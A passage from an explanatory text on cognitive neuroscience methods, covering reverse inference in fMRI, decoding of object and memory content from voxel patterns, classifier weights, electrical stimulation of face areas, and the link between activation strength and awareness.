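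A smaller region gave stronger evidence. With a 4-millimetre cube, the Bayes factor was 4.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 82%. With a 40-millimetre cube, it was 1.7, which raises it only to 63%. Researchers often define Broca's area as a region about as large as a 28-millimetre cube.

These figures are rough, because BrainMap's category of "language" covers many different processes and, as Poldrack notes, the choice of studies in the database may bias the estimates. Stelzer and colleagues object to databases of published results in general, because such databases inherit every false and missed activation in the original maps. Still, the problem extends beyond Broca's area. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* notes that some brain structures are active in many tasks, so their activation is weak evidence of which function is involved.

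BrainMap's counts record only whether an area was active, but the same reasoning applies to the size of a response. Return to areas A and B, and suppose that repeated measurements in each vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points around their averages. If the variation is Gaussian, a response of size *a* has a Bayes factor given by

ln(Bayes factor) = (*m*₁ − *m*₀)(*a* − (*m*₁ + *m*₀)/2) / *s*²

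where *m*₁ is the average response with language, *m*₀ the average without it and *s* the standard deviation. In area A, where the averages are 3.0 and 2.9, a response of 3.0 gives a Bayes factor of 1.1. In area B, where they are 0.5 and 0.1, a response of 0.5 gives 7.4. The smaller response is much better evidence of language because B seldom responds that strongly without it.

Within one area, the size of the response still affects the strength of the evidence. A response of 0.6 in B would give a Bayes factor of 20, while a response of 0.3 would give 1, which is no evidence either way. But we can interpret the size only if we know how often the area responds that strongly with and without the process.

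Researchers can also strengthen a reverse inference with evidence other than brain imaging. Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that emotion affects judgements about personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save several others. In these dilemmas, people took longer to call the act appropriate than inappropriate, while in impersonal dilemmas the pattern was reversed. Greene and colleagues took the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. If they are right, the response times raise the prior probability that emotion is involved, so the same brain activity supports a firmer conclusion.

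### Expected stimuli and weaker responses

A response can also get smaller while a classifier gets better at identifying the stimulus. In *Less Is More*, Kok, Jehee and de Lange (2012) played people a sound that predicted the orientation of a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes. Gratings with the expected orientation produced a smaller BOLD response in the primary visual cortex (V1) than gratings with an unexpected one, but a classifier trained on the pattern of activity across voxels identified the expected orientations better.

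*Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* also reports that expectation reduced the response less in voxels that preferred the expected orientation than in voxels that preferred the other one. The more expectation improved the classifier's performance, the more it tended to improve people's ability to tell orientations apart. This correlation suggests that the change in the pattern matters to perception, but doesn't establish it.

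Kok and colleagues propose that expectation *sharpens* the response, mainly by suppressing neurons that prefer stimuli other than the expected one. A rival account holds that expectation *dampens* the response, mainly by suppressing neurons that prefer the expected stimulus. These invented figures show what each account would predict for two voxels, one that prefers the orientation on the screen and one that prefers a different orientation.

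| | Voxel that prefers the stimulus | Other voxel | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected stimulus | 10 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Expected, with sharpening | 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Expected, with dampening | 7.5 | 6.5 | 14 | 1 |

The total falls by the same amount in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether sharpening or dampening has occurred. If the noise stays the same, sharpening makes the orientation easier to decode and dampening makes it harder.

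Later work has made the sharpening account less secure. Studies of people and macaques viewing pictures of objects found the opposite pattern, dampening, in higher visual areas, where suppression was greatest in neurons or voxels that preferred the expected picture. *Dampened sensory representations for expected input across the ventral visual stream* compared models of the two accounts and found that dampening fitted better in V1 as well. Each of the dampening model's best 156 settings (the top 2%) fitted the V1 data better than any other model did. The evidence was less clear in higher areas. *Expectation violations enhance neuronal encoding of sensory information* (Tang, Kheradpezhouh and colleagues, 2023) found that neurons in mouse V1 encoded stimuli better when the stimuli violated an expectation.

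In *Expectation Suppression in Early Visual Cortex Depends on Task Set*, St. John-Saaltink, Utzerath and colleagues (2015) found that the drop in activation also varied with the task. According to *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli*, learned expectations reduce the response to a stimulus only when people attend to it. This is compatible with Kok and colleagues' experiment, in which people attended to the gratings and the response fell whether or not the orientation mattered for the task.

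*Local expectation violations result in global activity gain in primary visual cortex* reports that an unexpected stimulus in one place raised activity across V1, beyond the part that responds to that stimulus. A stronger response in some part of V1 may therefore reflect a surprise elsewhere in the visual field. The effect was stronger in V1 than in the next two visual areas, V2 and V3, while spatial attention showed the opposite pattern.

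den Ouden, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating-Evoked Event-Related Potentials*, looked for effects of expectation with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. In their experiment, 48 people learned cues that predicted a grating's orientation with a probability between 10% and 90%. Expectation had no detectable effect on the average electrical response. Classifiers identified gratings with a 10% probability better than those with a 90% probability, the reverse of what sharpening predicts. EEG combines signals from large areas and could miss a change within V1, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict Kok and colleagues' result. It does make it harder to treat sharpening as a general effect of expectation. If dampening turns out to be correct, expected stimuli will be a case in which activation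 and information fall together.

### Remembered content without raised activity

Memory research provides firmer evidence that the strength of activation need not match how much content can be recovered from it. In *Decoding reveals the contents of visual working memory in early visual areas*, Harrison and Tong (2009) showed people two gratings with different orientations, one after the other. A cue then indicated which one to remember, and after an 11-second delay people compared it with a test grating. Because people saw both gratings on every trial and saw the cue only afterwards, a classifier could not identify the remembered orientation simply by detecting what they had seen.

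The classifier identified the remembered orientation from activity in early visual areas during the delay, with an average accuracy of more than 80%, where guessing would give 50%. It did so even in people whose overall activity had fallen to baseline. A pattern of activity can be distinctive even when its average is at baseline. Suppose one voxel is one unit above baseline and its neighbour one unit below when a person remembers the first orientation, and the two swap when the person remembers the second. The average is at baseline in both cases, but either voxel alone is enough to identify the orientation. Smoothing that blended the two voxels equally would erase the difference between the two patterns.

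In a second experiment, people saw gratings that were irrelevant to their task. The Psychologist reported that the patterns these gratings produced closely matched those from the memory experiment. Remembering an orientation therefore seems to involve many of the same groups of neurons as seeing it without paying attention. It is less certain that the patterns are the memory itself, because attention also affects early visual cortex, and people may keep an orientation in mind by attending to it. The classifier's success also does not prove that the rest of the brain uses these patterns to answer.

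In 2012, Riggall and Postle scanned people while they remembered the direction of moving dots over a delay. Classifiers could identify the direction from visual areas that showed no sustained rise in activity. Parts of the frontal and parietal cortex stayed more active throughout the delay, but classifiers could not identify the direction from them. An activation map of the delay would have highlighted those frontal and parietal areas and not the visual areas. The failure to decode is weaker evidence than the success, because frontal and parietal neurons might carry the direction in patterns too fine for voxels to capture.

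## Object information in weak brain responses

The fusiform face area responds most to faces, but its activity also rises somewhat when a person looks at a shoe or a chair. In a *distributed code*, the pattern of activity across many voxels represents the object, so a weak response to a shoe may be part of how the brain represents it. Someone who relies on the strongest-activation inference can ignore these smaller responses and conclude that this area represents faces and another represents shoes.

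Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues tested this possibility in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001). They studied the underside of the temporal lobe, which contains the face area and the place area. Six people in a scanner looked at grey pictures of faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes and chairs, and at unrecognisable scrambled images. They had to notice when the same face or object appeared twice in a row, photographed from a different angle. Each person completed 12 runs, each with one 24-second block per category. Haxby and colleagues analysed only *object-selective* voxels, whose responses differed reliably between categories, and did not smooth the data.

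### Correlating two halves of the data

They divided each person's data into even-numbered and odd-numbered runs. If the brain has a distinct pattern for chairs, the chair pattern from the even runs should resemble the chair pattern from the odd runs more closely than it resembles the shoe pattern. The measure of resemblance was the correlation between two patterns *x* and *y*:

*r* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

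Here *x*ᵢ is the value in voxel *i* and *x̄* is the average over voxels. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose four voxels all respond most to chairs. The invented figures below show their responses to faces and houses, as a percentage rise in the BOLD signal.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all eight categories | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Faces, even runs | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
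| Faces, odd runs | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Houses, odd runs | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Every response to a face or a house is below that voxel's average. The mean over the four voxels is the same in all three rows, about 0.83, so a researcher who compared only average activation would find no difference between faces and houses.

Haxby and colleagues first subtracted each voxel's average response across all categories. The face responses then become (−0.1, −0.4, −0.2, −0.5) in the even runs and (−0.2, −0.5, −0.1, −0.4) in the odd runs, with a correlation of 0.8. The house responses in the odd runs become (−0.4, −0.1, −0.5, −0.2), and their correlation with the even-run face responses is −0.8. The within-category correlation is higher, so the comparison correctly identifies the even-run pattern as a response to faces. Without the subtraction, the two correlations would have been 0.93 and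 0.75, because voxel 2 responds fairly strongly to every category and makes all the patterns similar.

Adding the same amount to every voxel's response to faces would leave these correlations unchanged. The method therefore depends only on how the voxels' responses differ from one another, not on their average strength.

### Removing the most responsive voxels

The correlations identified the right category in 96% of comparisons between two categories, where guessing would give 50%. There were no errors for faces, houses or scrambled images, and accuracy for bottles, scissors and shoes was 90% to 92%. In a stricter test, the within-category correlation had to be higher than the correlations with all seven other categories. This happened 83% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%.

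To test whether this success came entirely from the voxels that prefer each category, Haxby and colleagues repeated every comparison without the voxels that responded most to either of the two categories in either half of the data. When comparing faces and shoes, for instance, they removed every voxel that preferred faces or shoes. This removed about a third of the object-selective cortex on average, but accuracy fell only to 94%. Some signal could still have leaked from the removed voxels into their neighbours, so the researchers removed the neighbours as well. Accuracy was still 92% with the remaining 42% of the voxels.

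Pictures in one category may also share simple properties, such as brightness or contrast, and these alone could produce similar patterns. To check this, Haxby and colleagues went back to an earlier experiment with photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. They matched the patterns for photographs with those for drawings, again without the most responsive voxels, and identified the category 96% of the time.

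The experiment is strong evidence that an observer can identify an object without the voxels that respond more to it than to other objects. It is weaker evidence that faint responses carry object information, because a voxel that responds most to cats may respond almost as much to faces. The analysis comparing faces with shoes included such voxels, however active they were.

Haxby and colleagues also analyzed the regions that responded most to a single category. In the region that responded most to faces, accuracy was 83%. This is an average over all pairs of categories, including those with faces, so it overstates how well the region separates other objects. Accuracy there was 70% for shoes, which was not reliably better than chance with six people, and 99% for houses. In the region that responded most to houses, which was three times as large, the average was 93%.

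Haxby and colleagues concluded that the face area is part of a wider representation of all objects. They compared this representation to colour vision, in which some neurons signal red against green and others yellow against blue. When a hue produces the largest possible red response, a small response in the yellow-blue neurons still determines whether the hue looks more orange or more violet.

### Specialised areas or a combinatorial code

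Spiridon and Kanwisher ran a similar experiment in 2002 and drew a different conclusion. According to Cowell and Cottrell's *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces?* (2013), Spiridon and Kanwisher first tested whether the patterns depended on particular pictures. The two halves of the data came from identical pictures, different views of the same objects, or different objects of the same kind. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases, so the patterns carried information about categories.

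Spiridon and Kanwisher then took the 30 voxels most selective for each category, regardless of location. The 30 face voxels were better for identifying faces than for identifying anything else. No other set showed this advantage for its own category. The shoe voxels, for example, were not especially good for identifying shoes. Spiridon and Kanwisher took this difference as evidence that some neurons specialise in faces.

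Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby argued in 2004 for a *combinatorial code*, in which each category corresponds to a combination of responses and the same voxels take part in many combinations. Ten units that are each either on or off can represent only ten categories if each category has its own unit, but they have 1,024 possible combinations, so a combinatorial code has a much larger capacity. Haxby and colleagues had made a similar point about the virtually unlimited number of objects that people can tell apart.

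Both sides accept that the face area contains some information about other objects, but they disagree about whether the brain uses it to represent those objects. A voxel contains so many neurons that both views can explain its weak response to a shoe. Nine-tenths of its active neurons might respond only to faces while the others respond to various objects, or every neuron might respond a little to shoes. Haxby and colleagues allowed that sites responding only to faces might lie among less selective ones, but added that most face-selective sites in recordings from the brain's surface also responded somewhat to other things.

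### A model without a face module

To test whether the results require a specialised mechanism, Cowell and Cottrell built a model of object vision without one. They trained it on pictures from Haxby's experiment, leaving out the cats and the scrambled images. Filters resembling neurons in the primary visual cortex processed each picture, and a statistical method then reduced the output to 20 numbers. These went to a *Kohonen network*, a square grid of units, each with its own list of 20 weights.

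When a picture arrives, the most active unit moves its weights towards the picture's 20 numbers, and nearby units move theirs by less:

new weight = old weight + *η* exp(−(*d*/*G*)²) × (input − old weight)

Here *d* is a unit's distance from the most active one, *η* is the learning rate and *G* sets how far the effect spreads. A unit at distance *G* moves 37% as far towards the input as the most active unit. Neighbouring units therefore come to respond to similar pictures, and patches that respond most strongly to faces or houses form even though the pictures are unlabelled.

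Cowell and Cottrell trained 100 of these networks, analysed the units as if they were voxels, and reproduced Haxby's main results. Average accuracy was 85% with all the object-selective units, 85% without those that preferred either category, and 81% with the face units alone. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Haxby's. Because the model had no noise, checking which correlation was higher gave 100% accuracy, so Cowell and Cottrell instead converted the correlations into probabilities using a constant they chose. The better evidence of a match with Haxby's results is that accuracy hardly changed when they removed the units that preferred either category, and that faces were the easiest category to identify, as in the brain.

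The same networks also reproduced Spiridon and Kanwisher's result. The 30 units most selective for faces identified faces with 85% accuracy, and bottles, the next best category, with 81%. The shoe units identified shoes with only 69% accuracy, lower than their accuracy for any other category.

Similarities among the pictures explain this result. Faces look much like one another and unlike bottles, scissors or shoes, so they activated units that the other objects mostly didn't. Scissors and shoes activated many of the same units, and different shoes could produce quite different patterns. A brain that arranged pictures by similarity could therefore show a special advantage for faces without a mechanism specific to them.

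This undermines Spiridon and Kanwisher's argument but does not show that they were wrong. Cowell and Cottrell say that their simulations cannot rule out a face module, but they prefer an explanation without one because it is simpler. Their model also fails to reproduce the finding that voxels responding most strongly to faces or houses far outnumber those responding most strongly to other objects. A fairer experiment would use categories matched for how similar their members are to each other and to everything else.

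### Other objects in view

Haxby's participants saw one object at a time. In 2007, Reddy and Kanwisher asked whether the patterns persist when several objects are in view. They argued that clutter degrades information about an area's preferred category less than information about other categories. If so, the face area would be a poor source of information about shoes in an ordinary room.

Recordings from monkeys suggest how the information could disappear. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* describes how neurons in face and body areas responded to two objects shown together. When a face appeared with another object, neurons in the hemisphere opposite the face responded as if only the face were there. In the other hemisphere, neurons averaged their responses to the two. The face-only response persisted when the face had low contrast, which should have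 made it attract less attention, so attention probably doesn't explain it.

Suppose a neuron fires 50 spikes for a face, 10 for a shoe and 14 for a chair when each is shown alone. If the face determines the response to a pair, the neuron fires 50 spikes whether the other object is a shoe or a chair, so the response carries no information about that object. If the neuron averages its responses to the two objects, it fires 30 spikes for the face with the shoe and 32 for the face with the chair. The difference between the shoe and the chair shrinks from four spikes to two, so it is harder to detect but still present.

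Clutter doesn't always have such an effect. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* reports an experiment in which 25 people saw objects on plain or cluttered backgrounds. Classifiers could identify an object's category from responses in the visual area V4 and the lateral occipital cortex, even when the object changed position. The amount of clutter made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the findings from monkeys, because the experiment tested a single object against a background, not the weak trace of one object in an area that responds strongly to another.

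### Decodable information that the brain may not use

A classifier can have a large advantage over a single neuron because it combines many more voxels. Suppose a voxel's average responses to two objects differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. With Gaussian noise, the best guess from that voxel is right 54% of the time. For *n* such voxels with independent noise, the accuracy is

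accuracy = Φ(0.1 √*n*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 voxels this gives 84%, but a neuron that received input from only four of them could support an accuracy of no more than 58%.

de-Wit and colleagues describe this as a difference between the *experimenter as receiver* and the *cortex as receiver*. They illustrate it with the maps in visual cortex, where neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring neurons. An experimenter can work out from such a map where objects are. But a neuron elsewhere in the brain has no obvious way to detect that two neurons in the map lie next to each other. A brain-damaged patient known as DF has such a map in the primary visual cortex, yet is severely impaired at judging where objects are in relation to each other. DF's case shows that the map isn't enough for these judgements, though a healthy brain may still use it.

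Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) found that a classifier's mistakes matched people's only for patterns in the lateral occipital cortex. Patterns in earlier visual areas may still play a role, because later areas might transform them into the ones that guide the answer, as de-Wit and colleagues point out. The primary visual cortex sends its output mainly to other visual areas, so it could affect behaviour only after several further steps, and noise at each step would weaken the match. Haxby and colleagues did not compare their patterns with people's answers.

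Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) reject what they call the *decoder's dictum*, the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They reject it for much the same reasons as de-Wit and colleagues. Their objection applies to Haxby's conclusion about the face area as much as to any other decoding result.

Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* that research on these areas should start from the visual properties that matter for behaviour in real surroundings. They accept that searching for areas selective for faces, scenes or tools has produced valuable insights, but think that stimulus category gives an incomplete picture. On their approach, whether the face area "represents shoes" matters less than whether its response helps people do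 anything with shoes. Their argument is about what to study, so it doesn't settle the older dispute.

### Why large classifier weights can mislead

Researchers who have trained a successful classifier often want to know which voxels it relied on. A *linear* classifier, the most common kind, multiplies each voxel's activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

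A linear decoder may choose "face" if its score, a weighted sum of voxel responses, is positive and "house" if it is negative. Haufe and colleagues explained in 2014 why the voxels with the largest weights don't necessarily represent the difference between faces and houses. Probes of artificial networks can be misinterpreted in the same way.

Let *s* be 1 when a person sees a face and −1 when they see a house, and let *n* be a fluctuation unrelated to the picture, perhaps caused by breathing. Suppose voxel 1 measures *s* + *n* and voxel 2 measures *n*/2. Subtracting twice voxel 2's activation from voxel 1's removes the fluctuation and leaves *s*, so the classifier's ideal weights are 1 and −2. The weight with the larger magnitude belongs to voxel 2, which carries no information about the picture on its own and only helps the classifier cancel noise.

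Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into an *activation pattern*, which shows how each voxel's activation changes with the content:

*a* = *C w* / *σ*²

where *C* is the matrix of covariances between voxels and *σ*² is the variance of the classifier's score. If faces and houses are equally common and *n* has a variance of 9, then voxel 1 has a variance of 10, voxel 2 has a variance of 2.25, and their covariance is 4.5. The variance of the score is 1. Multiplying out gives 10 − 9 = 1 for voxel 1 and 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 for voxel 2, so the activation pattern correctly shows that only voxel 1 responds to the difference.

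An informative voxel may also have a small weight. If two voxels carry the same signal with the same noise, a classifier can put all the weight on one and none on the other without losing accuracy. Weights also depend on the scale of measurement, since a voxel whose values are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect.

Huth, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity*, trained classifiers on brain scans of seven people watching two hours of film. They used the 5,000 voxels in each brain whose responses the film's categories predicted best, with three time points for each voxel, so each category's classifier had 15,000 weights. They note that objects and actions in natural scenes tend to occur together. A classifier for cars could therefore give large weights to voxels that respond to roads. Even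 the activation pattern would not correct this, because those voxels are more active when there is a car in the scene.

### Stimulating face areas

Electrically stimulating a face area can show what happens when its activity changes. In people, researchers can do this only when doctors have implanted electrodes for medical reasons, so most experiments involve very few patients.

In *Electrical stimulation of human fusiform face-selective regions distorts face perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) studied one patient with electrodes on the right side of the brain. Two neighbouring electrodes lay over areas that both fMRI and electrical recordings had identified as face-selective. When the researchers passed a current through these electrodes, the faces of people in the room appeared "metamorphosed" to the patient, while other objects looked the same as before. Pretending to stimulate,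 or stimulating nearby electrodes that were not face-selective, did not change how faces looked.

In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) tested whether stimulating the face area changes how other objects look. Their patient saw an illusory face whatever object he was looking at. Stimulating nearby sites that responded more strongly to colour produced illusory rainbows. The face or rainbow seemed to appear on top of the objects, which themselves looked unchanged. Schalk and colleagues concluded that some regions of cortex play a causal role in only one mental process, and warned against assuming that decodable information affects behaviour.

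This is the best evidence that the face area has a specialised role, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the area contributes equally to every object. It is less decisive against a distributed code. If the brain combines responses from a wide area, a current that activates mainly face-preferring neurons would add a strong face component but leave the response to the object in other areas largely intact, so the patient might see both the face and the object. A patient who reports that an object looks the same may also be worse than before at distinguishing it from similar objects.

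Nobody has explained why the two patients' experiences differed. Discover's *Facephenes* points out that Parvizi's patient saw real faces change but did not report faces where there were none. Schalk's patient saw faces where there were none and also saw real faces change, saying that the experimenter's face was turning into an anime character.

Other experiments show that stimulating a site that responds strongly to faces doesn't always change how faces look. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, stimulated face-selective sites in ten patients. Stimulating sites on the right could change how faces looked, but stimulating equally selective sites on the left produced only other visual effects, such as flashes of light. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports distortions at some face-selective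 sites but not others, although it describes the patients' reports as anecdotal because the bedside tests were not well controlled.

The effect of stimulation may also depend on areas far from the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient with electrodes in several parts of the face network. Stimulating any of four face-selective regions made distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere, respond less selectively to faces. A change in perception therefore doesn't prove that the stimulated tissue alone produced it.

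To find out whether the face area's weak responses to shoes matter, researchers would need to disrupt the area while people distinguish shoes from bottles, and measure their speed and accuracy. The test would have to be sensitive, because even with faces, stimulation that distorted how Parvizi's patient saw the people in the room did not significantly impair the patient's ability to name pictures of famous people.

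## Activation strength and awareness of a stimulus

Electrical stimulation of the face area can distort the faces a person sees, so activity there probably affects experience. We can't infer from this how strong the activity has to be before the person is aware of a face. Perhaps the same areas respond to a stimulus whether or not the person notices it, and awareness depends on the strength of the response. If this *strength hypothesis* is right, a researcher who measures a large enough response in the face area can conclude that the person is experiencing a face.

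### Rivalry and invisible pictures

Binocular rivalry supports the hypothesis. Tong, Nakayama and colleagues found in *Binocular rivalry and visual awareness in human extrastriate cortex* (1998) that activity in the face and place areas followed people's experience. Activity also follows experience much earlier in visual processing. Polonsky, Blake and colleagues used two patterns of different contrast in *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception* and found that responses in the primary visual cortex (V1) fluctuated strongly as perception switched between the patterns.

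In rivalry, however, the brain suppresses one picture in favour of the other, and frontal and parietal areas that take part in the suppression are also active. A weak response in the face area might show only that the brain has already suppressed the face. Moutoussis and Zeki (2002), in *The relationship between cortical activation and perception investigated with invisible stimuli*, avoided this problem by making a picture invisible without a competing picture.

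When a red square is flashed briefly to one eye and a green square to the same place in the other, the two colours fuse into yellow. Moutoussis and Zeki showed one eye a red face on a green background and the other eye the same face in green on red. The two colours were equally bright, and flashes of about 50 milliseconds with gaps of about 150 milliseconds prevented binocular rivalry. The colours fused at every point, so the face was invisible. When both eyes received the same version, the face was easy to see.

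Moutoussis and Zeki showed seven people in a scanner visible and invisible drawings of faces and houses, and the people pressed a button to report a face, a house or nothing. The invisible drawings activated much the same visual areas as the visible ones, though less extensively. Part of the fusiform gyrus responded more to invisible faces than to invisible houses, and part of the parahippocampal gyrus did the reverse. In most of the places examined, the response was stronger when people could see the drawing. Moutoussis and Zeki concluded that no separate "perceptual" area exists, and that a higher level of activity in the specialised area makes the difference between processing a stimulus and perceiving it. They add that activity in other areas probably matters too.

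People reported seeing 5% to 10% of the drawings meant to be invisible, and the main comparisons left those trials out. Before the scan, each of the seven people also had to guess "face" or "house" for 32 invisible drawings. The average score was 52.7% and the best was 59.4%, or 19 out of 32. Someone guessing at random would get at least 19 right about one time in five, so these scores give no sign that anyone could see the drawings. But they don't rule out slight sensitivity, because the average has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points in each direction.

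The brain data have their own weaknesses. The analysis ignored how much the effect varied from person to person, so its results describe these seven people and may not generalise. The comparison between visible and invisible drawings also changed more than visibility, because the two eyes received matching colours in one case and conflicting colours in the other. Moutoussis and Zeki did show people plain coloured fields that either matched or conflicted. They could have used them to remove this difference:

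effect of visibility = (visible drawing − matching fields) − (invisible drawing − conflicting fields)

They subtracted the response to plain fields when they mapped the response to each kind of drawing, but not when they directly compared visible drawings with invisible ones. Some of the extra activity may therefore be a response to matching colours. The evidence that the specialised areas respond selectively to invisible pictures is better, because it comes from comparing faces with houses, both shown in conflicting colours.

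### Faces that G.K. did not report

Damage to the right parietal lobe can cause *extinction*. A patient with this condition can see a single object on either side, but misses the object on the left when another appears on the right. The visual cortex is often intact, so researchers can measure its response to an object the patient doesn't see.

In *Unconscious activation of visual cortex in the damaged right hemisphere* (2000), Geraint Rees and his colleagues studied a patient known as G.K. They briefly showed him pictures of faces and houses on the left, on the right or on both sides, and he pressed a button to indicate where he had seen something. When there were two pictures, he usually reported only the one on the right. The researchers compared these trials with trials that had only a picture on the right. G.K. gave the same answer in both, but the unseen picture on the left activated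 V1 and neighbouring areas in his right hemisphere, which receives signals from the left side of space.

The response also depended somewhat on whether the unseen picture was a face or a house, but this effect appeared only at a low statistical threshold. It peaked slightly to one side of the face area and extended into it (Driver, Vuilleumier and colleagues, *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Evoked Potential Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, 2001). A second experiment, with a trial every three seconds instead of nine, produced stronger evidence. Rees, Wojciulik and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of conscious and unconscious vision in parietal extinction* (2002), call the face area's response to unseen faces "robust".

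In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block uses these experiments in a philosophical argument, writing that when G.K. claims not to see a face, his face area lights up "almost as much" as when he reports one. The first experiment can't support this comparison, because G.K. missed the left picture on all or nearly all trials with two pictures. By the second experiment, he had partly recovered and missed it on only 28% of these trials. In that experiment, his right ventral visual cortex, which includes the face area, was more active when he saw the left picture than when he didn't.

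Driver and colleagues report the direction of this difference but not its size, and only for the ventral cortex, not the face area in particular. With enough trials, the difference could be reliable whether the response to unseen faces was 10% or 50% weaker. Block's phrase may be accurate, but a significant difference in the ventral cortex is no evidence for it.

Results from another patient, C.W., support the same conclusion. Vuilleumier, Sagiv and colleagues (2001) arranged their pictures so that C.W. would see only some of the faces on the left, and he missed 68% of them when there was a competing picture. Unseen faces still activated V1 and the inferior temporal cortex on the right. Seen faces produced more activity in V1, in the fusiform gyri of both hemispheres and in the left parietal cortex. Activity in the fusiform gyrus also rose and fell more closely with activity in left parietal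 and frontal areas when C.W. saw the face. So both patients responded more strongly to seen faces than to unseen ones, but the responses also differed in ways that the strength hypothesis doesn't cover.

However, in EEG recordings from G.K., two early responses to a picture, P1 and N1, seemed to be missing over his damaged hemisphere when he failed to see the picture. The N170, a response about 170 milliseconds after a face appears, was missing too. But it was also missing over that hemisphere when G.K. saw a single face, so its absence couldn't explain why he failed to see other faces.

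### Three readings of the same response

Block distinguishes two meanings of "the neural basis of an experience". The *core* neural basis is whatever distinguishes one experience from another, such as seeing a face from seeing a house. The *total* neural basis is the whole set of neural conditions that is sufficient for the experience. Activity in the face area is a candidate for the core basis of seeing a face. Nobody thinks it is the total basis, since a face area kept alive in a bottle presumably wouldn't experience anything.

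G.K.'s case then has three possible readings. He may experience the face without knowing it, because he can't attend to it. He may have no such experience, because activity in the face area is only part of the core basis and another part is missing. Or the face area's activity may be the whole core basis, but G.K. lacks something else that any experience requires, perhaps certain connections between the cortex and deeper parts of the brain.

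All three readings predict that G.K. will not report a face, so his reports can't help us choose between them. Looking for a better brain signal doesn't solve the problem, because researchers rely on reports to identify the signal. Suppose they find activity that is present whenever people report a face and absent in G.K. It might be part of the experience, in which case he doesn't experience the face. Or it might be part of the processes that let people access and report their experiences, in which case he could experience the face without it.

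Block contrasts this with the study of water. Chemists can draw conclusions about water that nobody will ever observe, because they already know that our access to water is not part of what water is. We don't know whether our access to experience is part of what experience is, but Block thinks evidence can settle the question if one answer makes better sense of psychology and neuroscience together. He argues that access isn't part of experience, though he doesn't use the argument to decide what G.K. experiences.

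If G.K.'s face area responded much more weakly to unseen faces than to seen ones, a defender of the strength hypothesis could adopt a version of the second reading, in which the missing part of the core basis is more activity in the same area. That version would be much harder to maintain if the two responses were nearly equal.

### Direction, norm and reproducibility

In *Reproducibility Distinguishes Conscious from Nonconscious Neural Representations* (2010), Schurger and his colleagues tested the prediction that the direction of the activation vector would vary less from trial to trial when people were aware of the stimulus, even if the vector's norm, their measure of intensity, stayed the same.

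Two invented pairs of trials show how this could happen with two voxels. If a visible face produces (3, 4) on one trial and (4, 3) on the next, the two vectors are 16 degrees apart. If an invisible face produces (5, 0) and then (3, 4), they are 53 degrees apart. All four vectors have a norm of 5. The angle *φ* between two vectors *x* and *y* comes from

cos *φ* = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

where *x* · *y* is the sum of the products of matching entries.

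Schurger showed twelve people line drawings of faces and houses, using Moutoussis and Zeki's colour method to hide them. On every trial, people chose "face" or "house" and then placed a high or low bet on their answer. The bets were a second test of awareness, because someone who glimpses the drawing should bet high more often when the answer is right. With visible drawings, people were almost always right and always bet high. With invisible drawings, they were right 54% of the time, just short of a significant difference from chance, and their bets had no detectable relation to whether they were right.

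A classifier given activity from the temporal lobes identified the category of visible drawings with 63% accuracy and that of invisible drawings with 58%. Both were reliably above chance (50%) but not reliably different from each other. A classifier trained on visible drawings and tested on invisible ones, or the reverse, performed at chance.

| Trained on | Tested on visible | Tested on invisible |
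|---|---|---|
| Visible | 63% | 48% |
| Invisible | 52% | 58% |

If an invisible face produced a fainter copy of the pattern for a visible face, training a classifier on visible drawings should have helped it classify invisible ones. Its accuracy of only 52% on invisible drawings therefore counts against the strength hypothesis, but not decisively. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 58%, which is what a classifier trained and tested on invisible drawings achieved.

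Schurger then chose two sets of voxels, one that best distinguished faces from houses when the drawings were visible and one that did so when they were invisible. The sets hardly overlapped. In the second set, the direction of the vector varied less between trials when people could see the drawing, as he had predicted. From the moment the drawing appeared, this variation fell for visible drawings and rose for invisible ones. In the first set there was no difference. This is awkward for the theory, because the classifier found information about the drawings people were aware of in the first set. If awareness makes the representation of a face more reproducible, we would expect the effect there.

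### What the null result on norm can support

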